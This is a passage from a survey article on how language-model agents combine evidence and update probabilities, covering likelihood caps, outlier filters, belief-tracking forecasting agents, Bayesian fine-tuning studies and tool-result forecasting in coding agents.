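| LEAP without a prior | 0.643 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.709 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated calls | 0.714 | 0.122 |
| LEAP | 0.728 | 0.088 |

Without the prior, LEAP did slightly worse than a single prompt. Giving the single prompt the same prior closed about a third of its gap to LEAP without repeated calls, which used slightly fewer tokens. So the separate readings and the arithmetic seem to help beyond what the prior contributes, although 60 questions are too few to be sure of the smaller differences. Grouping by source made the forecasts less overconfident, as expected if several items repeat one report.

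The exact size of the likelihoods hardly affected the score. Halving every log-likelihood ratio gave 0.718 and doubling them gave 0.721. This is reassuring for a developer who has to choose the numbers in the table, but it also means the developer can't use the score to check whether those numbers are right.

### What a cap prevents and what it costs

Suppose a bug fix starts with even odds of working, and five weak checks each double those odds, bringing them to 32 to 1. A model then reads a sixth output and estimates that it is 1,000 times more probable if the fix is broken. The odds fall to 32 to 1,000, a probability of 3%. If the ratio for any one output is capped at 20, the odds are 32 to 20, or 62%. If the model misread the sixth output, the cap has kept one error from outweighing five good results.

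If the model was right, though, the cap has left the agent fairly confident in a broken fix. A second independent output of the same kind would correct this by lowering the odds to 32 to 400, or 7%. With a cap, the agent therefore needs confirmation even when a single result is decisive. That may be reasonable when another test is easy to run, but it works poorly when the agent can measure only once.

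A developer can base the limit on how the tool fails. Suppose a test gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time when it works, so that its likelihood ratio is 999. If it malfunctions on 2% of runs and then returns a random verdict, the ratio falls to about 90:

(0.98 × 0.999 + 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.01) = 90

No result from this test should move the odds by more than that. The reliability formula in the coding controller also limits how far a result can move the odds, but unlike a fixed cap, its limit rises as the check handles more programs without a mistake. If a check has passed all 18 correct programs and none of 18 incorrect ones, the estimated pass rates are 19/20 and 1/20, so a pass multiplies the odds by 19. After 198 programs of each kind with no mistakes, a pass would multiply them by 199.

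If LEAP has calculated a prior from historical data, it also discards any item whose value is more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean. In one example, the question was how high Apple's share price would go on 23 January 2026. The previous seven daily highs gave a prior with a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. LEAP discarded an analyst's target price of $190, which the model had misread as an estimate of the next day's high.

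The rule made little difference here. LEAP had already given the $190 reading a standard deviation of $47.50, so including it would have lowered the final estimate by only about $0.85, from $250.16 to $249.30. The actual high was $249.41, so both the estimate that included the erroneous reading and the single prompt's forecast of $249.00 were closer than LEAP's, though one case can't show which method is better.

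The same rule could do harm after a sudden price change. Four standard deviations were about $30, or 12% of the price. If Apple's shares had fallen 15% overnight, the rule would have discarded every accurate report of the new price, however many there were, because it is applied to each report separately. A better rule would include the chance of an error in each reading's likelihood, as in the earlier example of a reading of 90 among readings near 50. Several independent reports of the same surprising price could then outweigh the prior.

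Discounts for agreement have a similar drawback. Suppose three independent items each multiply the odds by about 5.7, for a combined factor of 182. If the second item's log odds are given a weight of one half and the third's a weight of one third (invented figures), the combined factor is only 24. The discount protects against counting hidden copies as separate evidence, but when the items are independent, it builds sample-size neglect into the code.

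### Likelihoods that come from a model

Asking a model for a likelihood instead of a conclusion doesn't guarantee a sensible number. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked how probable a clue about someone was if the person was a pilot, and if the person was a flight attendant. Claude and GPT-4o gave a probability of exactly zero for the flight attendant in 91 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the person's gender. People did so in about 24%. A zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, and then no later evidence can change the conclusion. Software that uses a model's likelihoods needs at least a lower limit above zero.

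Models' probabilities can also contradict one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even when their confidence matched their accuracy on average. Labels such as "strong support" avoid false precision, but they don't have a fixed meaning. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) asked 19 models what probabilities they attach to eleven expressions of uncertainty. The models' figures for negative expressions such as "improbable" were systematically too high. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. LEAP doesn't account for these differences because it uses one table for all models.

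Repeating the question reveals only some of these errors. If a model misreads an item the same way ten times, its answers agree, so LEAP does not weaken the likelihood. Ten answers about one item measure the model's consistency and contain no more evidence about the world than the item itself.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, use repeated answers more directly, in a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. The system asks the model up to 30 times whether a hypothesis is true before the experiment and 30 times after it, then adds up the answers. An adjustable evidence weight, w, multiplies the second set:

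belief = (1 + earlier yeses + w × later yeses) / (2 + earlier answers + w × later answers)

With 30 yeses out of 30 before the experiment and 15 out of 30 after it, the belief is 46/62, or 74%, if w is 1. Raising w to 3 lowers the belief to 62%. The system asks the same number of questions whether the experiment had 50 participants or 5,000, so the calculation ignores the sample size unless someone adjusts w or the model's answers reflect the difference.

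Agarwal and colleagues tested the update on the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. GPT-4o's prior was 96%. After reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the model on its own gave 51%, while the explicit update gave 74%. They regard this as a success because the update kept some of the prior. But if the facts on each side were equally strong and independent, their likelihood ratios would cancel and the belief should have stayed at 96%. The code added the answers correctly, but it treated balanced evidence as evidence for a probability near 50%.

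Some systems don't ask the model for likelihoods. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model writes each hypothesis as a program, and the software runs the program to measure how well it predicts the observations. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does something similar with candidate models of how a system changes over time. This addresses a weakness Gogleva and colleagues found in research agents, which did much better when told what each possible cause predicted. The model can still write a program that misrepresents the hypothesis, and many questions, such as whether a witness is credible, are hard to express in code.

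### Shared errors and missing hypotheses

Even if the likelihoods for each item are exact, adding their logarithms is correct only if the items' errors are independent. The coding controller measures how often each check is wrong, but not how often two checks are wrong about the same program. Suppose the public tests and the reviewer each pass 30% of incorrect programs. Both will pass 9% of incorrect programs if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they miss the same bugs. If both checks also pass every correct program, two passes have a likelihood ratio of 11 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. A developer could avoid this error by measuring how often each combination of results occurs, but the number of combinations doubles with each added check.

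LEAP relies on the model to identify shared sources. It treats two items as related if their source names contain the same words, ignoring word order and common words, so it would miss a shared source that the model named in two different ways. Keeping one item per source also discards information when reports from that source are only partly dependent, the same problem that made "count each source once" harmful in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Reading items separately also prevents the model from using one item to assess another. If one page reports a result and another says that the first page's data were faulty, a model given only the first page can't take that criticism into account.

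The calculation also has to include the true explanation. Suppose an agent is choosing between two causes that predict readings of 0.70 and 0.60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A reading of 0.90 is four standard deviations from the first prediction and six from the second, so it is about 22,000 times more probable under the first cause. If the two causes started out equally likely, the code gives the first a probability above 99.99%, even though the reading fits it very badly.

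Adding a "something else" hypothesis can expose the problem. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 1% and makes all readings from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the reading of 0.90, its probability rises to 88%. This gives the agent a reason to look for another explanation but doesn't identify one.

A language model can then propose new candidates. The Bayesian agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tries to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of objects. It keeps a list of 25 possible rules. After each observation, it has the model revise the least likely ones and keeps only the revisions that score better. The true rule can therefore join the list late, but only if the model proposes it.

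## Prompting and training models to update better

Code can combine evidence only when someone has written down the hypotheses and can supply sensible likelihoods. Other researchers try to make the model itself better at updating, by changing what it must write as it works or by training it. Many of their tests score only the final answer, which can improve for reasons unrelated to updating, such as better search queries.

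### A belief the agent has to rewrite at every step

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that searches the web to answer yes-or-no questions about future events. With every tool call, the agent has to write an updated belief containing:

- the probability that the answer is yes
- a confidence level of low, medium or high
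- the main evidence on each side
- the questions it still wants to investigate

The agent also gives a reason for any change in its belief. The software adds this belief and the tool's result to the text the model reads at the next step. After at most ten steps, the agent submits a probability. The software runs the agent five times on each question and averages the forecasts.

Despite the agent's name, the model estimates each new probability without a formula for updating the previous one. Murphy says that "we are not actually doing Bayesian inference in any technical sense".

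Murphy tested the belief field by comparing the same agent with and without it on 400 questions from a public benchmark. Half the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the prompts for these included the current crowd forecast. The other half mostly asked whether a published figure, such as a share price, would rise. The table uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always predicts 50% scores 50.

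| Model | Market questions, no field | Market questions, with field | Change on data questions | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Repeating the crowd forecast would have scored 81.5 on the market questions. So without the field, all three agents searched the web and ended up with worse forecasts than the crowd forecasts in their prompts.

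The field also made the Gemini agents more consistent. The standard deviation of market forecasts across the five runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030 for Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 for Flash, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. Restating a probability at every step may have kept the Gemini agents closer to the crowd forecast, so individual search results moved them less. This would explain why the field had so little effect on the data questions, which had no crowd forecast. It would also mean that the agents had become better at using their prior, not necessarily at combining search results. Murphy doesn't know why the field helped and suggests that it may also have led to better searches.

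One published run shows how far a single result can still move the agent's estimate. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After its first search, the agent put the chance at 5%. It then read that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and it raised its estimate to 65%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 35. The estimate stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then fell to 28% as the agent submitted its answer, because it finally considered that the site used static map images. The site did not make the change in time. The other four runs missed the point about static images, and the average forecast was 57%.

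Averaging the probabilities from several runs protects against one bad run but doesn't add up their evidence. Suppose five runs start from even odds and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each run ends at 75%, so the average is also 75%, but the combined evidence justifies odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%. Averaging is still a sensible choice here because runs of the same agent probably find many of the same pages.

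The field also doesn't record the number of observations, so a belief of 65% with medium confidence could rest on two pages or on twenty. In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the software deleted older tool results and kept only the latest belief and result. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the shortened version scored 75.1 and the full one 72.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The written belief therefore seems to preserve enough information for a forecast. A test like Li and colleagues' would show whether it also preserves the weight of the evidence.

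### The same evidence with explicit likelihoods

Murphy also compared the agent's own updates with a Bayesian calculation on the same search results, using 80 of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of results would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. Code turned each pair of ratings into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)

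It then multiplied the logarithm by a discount, to allow for overlap between the results, and added the product to the log-odds. The prior alone scored 63.1, the best version of the calculation scored 65.7, and the agent's own updates scored 70.4.

This result mostly reflects how poor these likelihoods were, so it conflicts less with LEAP's success than it seems to. The best version used a discount of 0.35, which Murphy chose on the same questions. With that discount, even ratings of 10 and 0 multiply the odds by only 21^0.35, or about 2.9. When the ratings took the full raw history into account, the best discount was zero, so the code did best by ignoring the evidence. The comparison shows that a model's overall judgement can beat a correct formula with bad inputs, but not whether the agent gave each search result the right weight.

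### Tying every change to a piece of evidence

The forecaster can change its probability without pointing to a new result, as it did when it submitted its WorldAtlas forecast. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose stricter rules for research agents. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol stores each hypothesis in a registry with its probability and full history. To change a probability, the agent has to attach a piece of evidence, state whether it counts for or against the hypothesis, and give a new probability with a reason. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent also has to certify that the method was sound, or the probability stays unchanged. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above, and as refuted only at 20% or below.

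The rules control when a belief can change, but the model determines by how much, so an agent can still go from 35% to 95% after one striking simulation.

The amount of evidence needed to reach a threshold also depends on a hypothesis's starting probability. A hypothesis that starts at 35% needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 7.4 to reach the 80% threshold, while one that starts at 70% needs only 1.7. In the experiments, every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as supported. The agents may have reserved high starting probabilities for good hypotheses, or they may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. When an agent merged several earlier hypotheses into a new one, the new one started at 81% on average, already above the threshold. This starting probability presumably reflects the evidence for the earlier hypotheses, so attaching the same evidence to the new one would count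 it twice.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave agents based on GPT-5.5 three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. On one question, they compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the agent with the protocol regularly went from evidence to a new belief to a verdict. But the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording belief changes, and each recorded change counted as an update. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates could count only if they appeared in its text. It may have updated its beliefs without writing that down, as GPT-4o apparently did with the silicon file.

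Agents using the protocol reversed some of their views. One hypothesis rose from 45% to 83%, and a plausible textbook explanation fell from 50% to 14%. The GPT-5.5 agents also settled or explicitly shelved every hypothesis. Weaker models used the protocol less well: GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open, and in one run GPT-4.1 did calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. So the protocol doesn't guarantee that an agent uses its evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions, so the main demonstrated benefit is a clearer record.

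### Learning from a Bayesian assistant's guesses

A belief field relies on whatever updating skill the model already has. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to improve that skill through training. The model recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, then learns which one the user preferred. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts with all 624 equally likely and updates their probabilities after each of the user's choices. Its recommendations are right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

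Untrained models learned little from the user's choices. Most improved by only a few percentage points between the first round and the fifth, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, reached 58%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or extending the task to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

The researchers then trained two versions of each of three small models, one to reproduce the user's actual choices and the other to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many early mistakes. The table gives accuracy after the final round. Random guessing gets 33% on flights. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

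| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian Assistant | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37% | 36% | 43% |
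| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian Assistant | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The assistant's guesses, even when wrong, teach a model better than correct answers do, because they depend only on evidence the model has and so show what that evidence supports. After one round, nobody could reliably work out the right answer from what the user has done so far. A model trained on correct answers therefore has to imitate choices that depend on information it doesn't have.

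The transfer to web shopping is the most useful result because the products are real and nobody can easily write an exact Bayesian program for them. Models trained directly on shopping data still did better.

Part of the study comes close to testing whether models weigh observations correctly. Some of the user's choices are more informative than others. For example, a choice between two flights that differ only in price directly reveals the user's preference about price. The untrained Gemma model did not respond to how informative the choices were. Both trained versions did, and the one taught by the Bayesian Assistant responded considerably more. This is evidence that training improved updating as well as final accuracy. But no test varied the number of choices while holding the strength of the evidence fixed, so the study can't show whether training reduced sample-size neglect.

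The researchers also had 500 people choose flights. The Bayesian-trained models predicted these choices better than the Bayesian Assistant, even though they were trained on its predictions. People sometimes chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences. The assistant's update depends on whether a set of preferences is compatible with each choice, so one careless choice can count heavily against the user's real preferences. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the trained models handle this noise better. The models may also have benefited from prior knowledge that most people like cheap flights, which the assistant's uniform prior doesn't include. Even models without Bayesian training predicted people's choices well from the start, though they didn't improve with more rounds.

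### Whether the trained models hold and use beliefs

A model could imitate the assistant's recommendations without forming similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked for such beliefs inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The version taught by the assistant matched its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers.

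Neither changing the order of the evidence nor replacing one of the user's choices with a random one significantly changed these figures, but three random choices lowered agreement. The test with one random choice is the closest in this work to a test of a single misleading result. However, it measured agreement with the assistant, which sees the same random choice, so it shows that the model reacted to that choice roughly as the assistant did, not that the model resisted it.

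The researchers estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations, then gave those beliefs to a program that calculated the best recommendation. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the model taught by the assistant, but from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers. The second model apparently held useful information about the user that it didn't use when choosing a flight. The result was similar when the researchers altered the internal beliefs. The first model's recommendations often changed as the new beliefs implied, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, while the second model scored 52%, close to chance.

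Training on the assistant's guesses therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how the model uses them, and most of the remaining error comes from the beliefs. These estimates are imperfect, since a simple decoder can miss information spread over many parts of a model.

Another experiment helps show whether models keep a running belief or reread the evidence. The researchers restricted which parts of the text the model could draw on. When information could only pass from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When the model could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. Neither route alone was enough to keep agreement at 84%, but the model depended more on rereading, which fits what Li and colleagues found in coin experiments with 8-billion-parameter models.

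Qiu and colleagues left open whether their method would help larger models or those trained to reason in words. The follow-up used the same small models from 2024, so it doesn't answer that question. A current model that can reason at length might work out a user's preferences without special training.

### Exact answers for copied reports

Flight choices are separate observations, but an agent's evidence often includes copies. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to distinguish separate observations from copies. Each prompt contains a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open, and a list of reports, each labeled as a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier report. The prompt also includes each source's record of correct and incorrect measurements, so a program can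 calculate the exact answer.

If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, its first new measurement has a likelihood ratio of

(c + 1) / (w + 1)

With eight correct and two incorrect measurements, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. A report that only repeats this measurement has a ratio of 1. A second measurement from the same source that agrees with the first has a ratio of 2.5 rather than 3, because both measurements depend on the same uncertain reliability. An agent instructed to count each source once would have ignored that second measurement.

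The training rewards correct probabilities on some prompts and correct relationships between prompts on others. Adding a copy of an earlier measurement should leave the log-odds unchanged. A new measurement should move them by the same amount whether or not copies came first, and the order of new measurements should not matter.

The researchers compared this method with training on correct probabilities alone. After eight successive copies, the comparison models' log-odds had drifted by 1.0 to 1.1 on average, enough to move 50% to about 73 to 75%. With the full method, the drift was about 0.1, which moves 50% to 52 or 53%. Across a range of unfamiliar prompts, the typical error in the response to new measurements fell by 41% in Qwen and 44% in Phi, but it was still about 0.4 in log-odds, the difference between 50% and 60%.

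A model could avoid drift by ignoring all new reports, so the researchers also compared pairs of reports with the same author and content, one labelled as a copy and the other as a new measurement. On average, the comparison models' responses to the two differed by 3 to 7% of the correct amount. With the full method, the difference rose to 77 or 78%, which shows that the models had learned to discount copies while still responding to new measurements.

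However, the comparison models were at a serious disadvantage because none of their training prompts contained a copied report. They could have learned that every report is new evidence, so part of the improvement may come simply from showing a model some copies. A fairer comparison would use models trained on correct probabilities for all the prompts, including those with copies.

Of the training studies here, this one tests most directly how models weight repeated reports, because it compares their change in belief with an exact answer. But it covers only a few new measurements at a time and doesn't test one extreme result against many modest ones. The models also answered single prompts that told them which reports were copies, which an agent would usually have to find out for itself.

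### Forecasting a tool's result before the call

In real software projects, nobody can calculate the exact belief an agent should hold, but a test result soon shows whether the agent's forecast was right. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to train coding agents. Before each tool call, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and predicts whether the check it is about to run will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also says whether it trusts its forecast or abstains. The software then runs the command and compares the result with the forecast.

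The model first learns this format from recorded solutions, and then practises on real tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. It earns a reward for a trusted forecast that proves right and a larger penalty for one that proves wrong:

penalty = reward × q / (1 − q)

Here q is the accuracy the researchers want from trusted forecasts. If q is 75%, the penalty for trusting a wrong forecast is three times the reward for trusting a right one, so trusting a forecast has a positive expected reward only if the forecast is more than 75% likely to be right. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty.

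The table shows the share of problems solved on the "Verified" version of SWE-Bench. All versions had reinforcement learning.

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written belief | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Written memory of past steps | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Forecasts, without step-by-step rewards | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

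Before reinforcement learning, agents that wrote forecasts scored only 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than those that didn't, so most of the gain came from training on whether the forecasts were right. The researchers repeated the tests for every version except the one without step-by-step rewards, but they retested the same trained models, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary across training runs.

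During training, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at forecasting test results rose from 44% to 69%. Some of this rise could have happened without better foresight, because the agent chooses which tests to run and more tests pass as its fixes improve. Even an agent that always predicted a pass would then be right more often. The forecasts still contain useful information. When an agent abstained or predicted a failure, the researchers had it propose three other actions and take the one with the best forecast, which solved another 0.6 to 2.4% of the problems.

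The 32-billion-parameter model also did better than the version without written beliefs on eleven tests outside agentic coding, including mathematics and science questions, averaging 83.3% compared with 77.1%. These tests measure general reasoning and don't require the model to combine repeated noisy results.

ANTE's main evaluation also doesn't measure how an agent updates its beliefs after several results. An agent could predict each test's result correctly and still give too much weight to a single pass from an unreliable test. The agent also forecasts only a single outcome, such as "pass". To calculate a likelihood ratio, it would have to estimate the probability of that outcome twice, once assuming its diagnosis of the bug is right and once assuming it is wrong.
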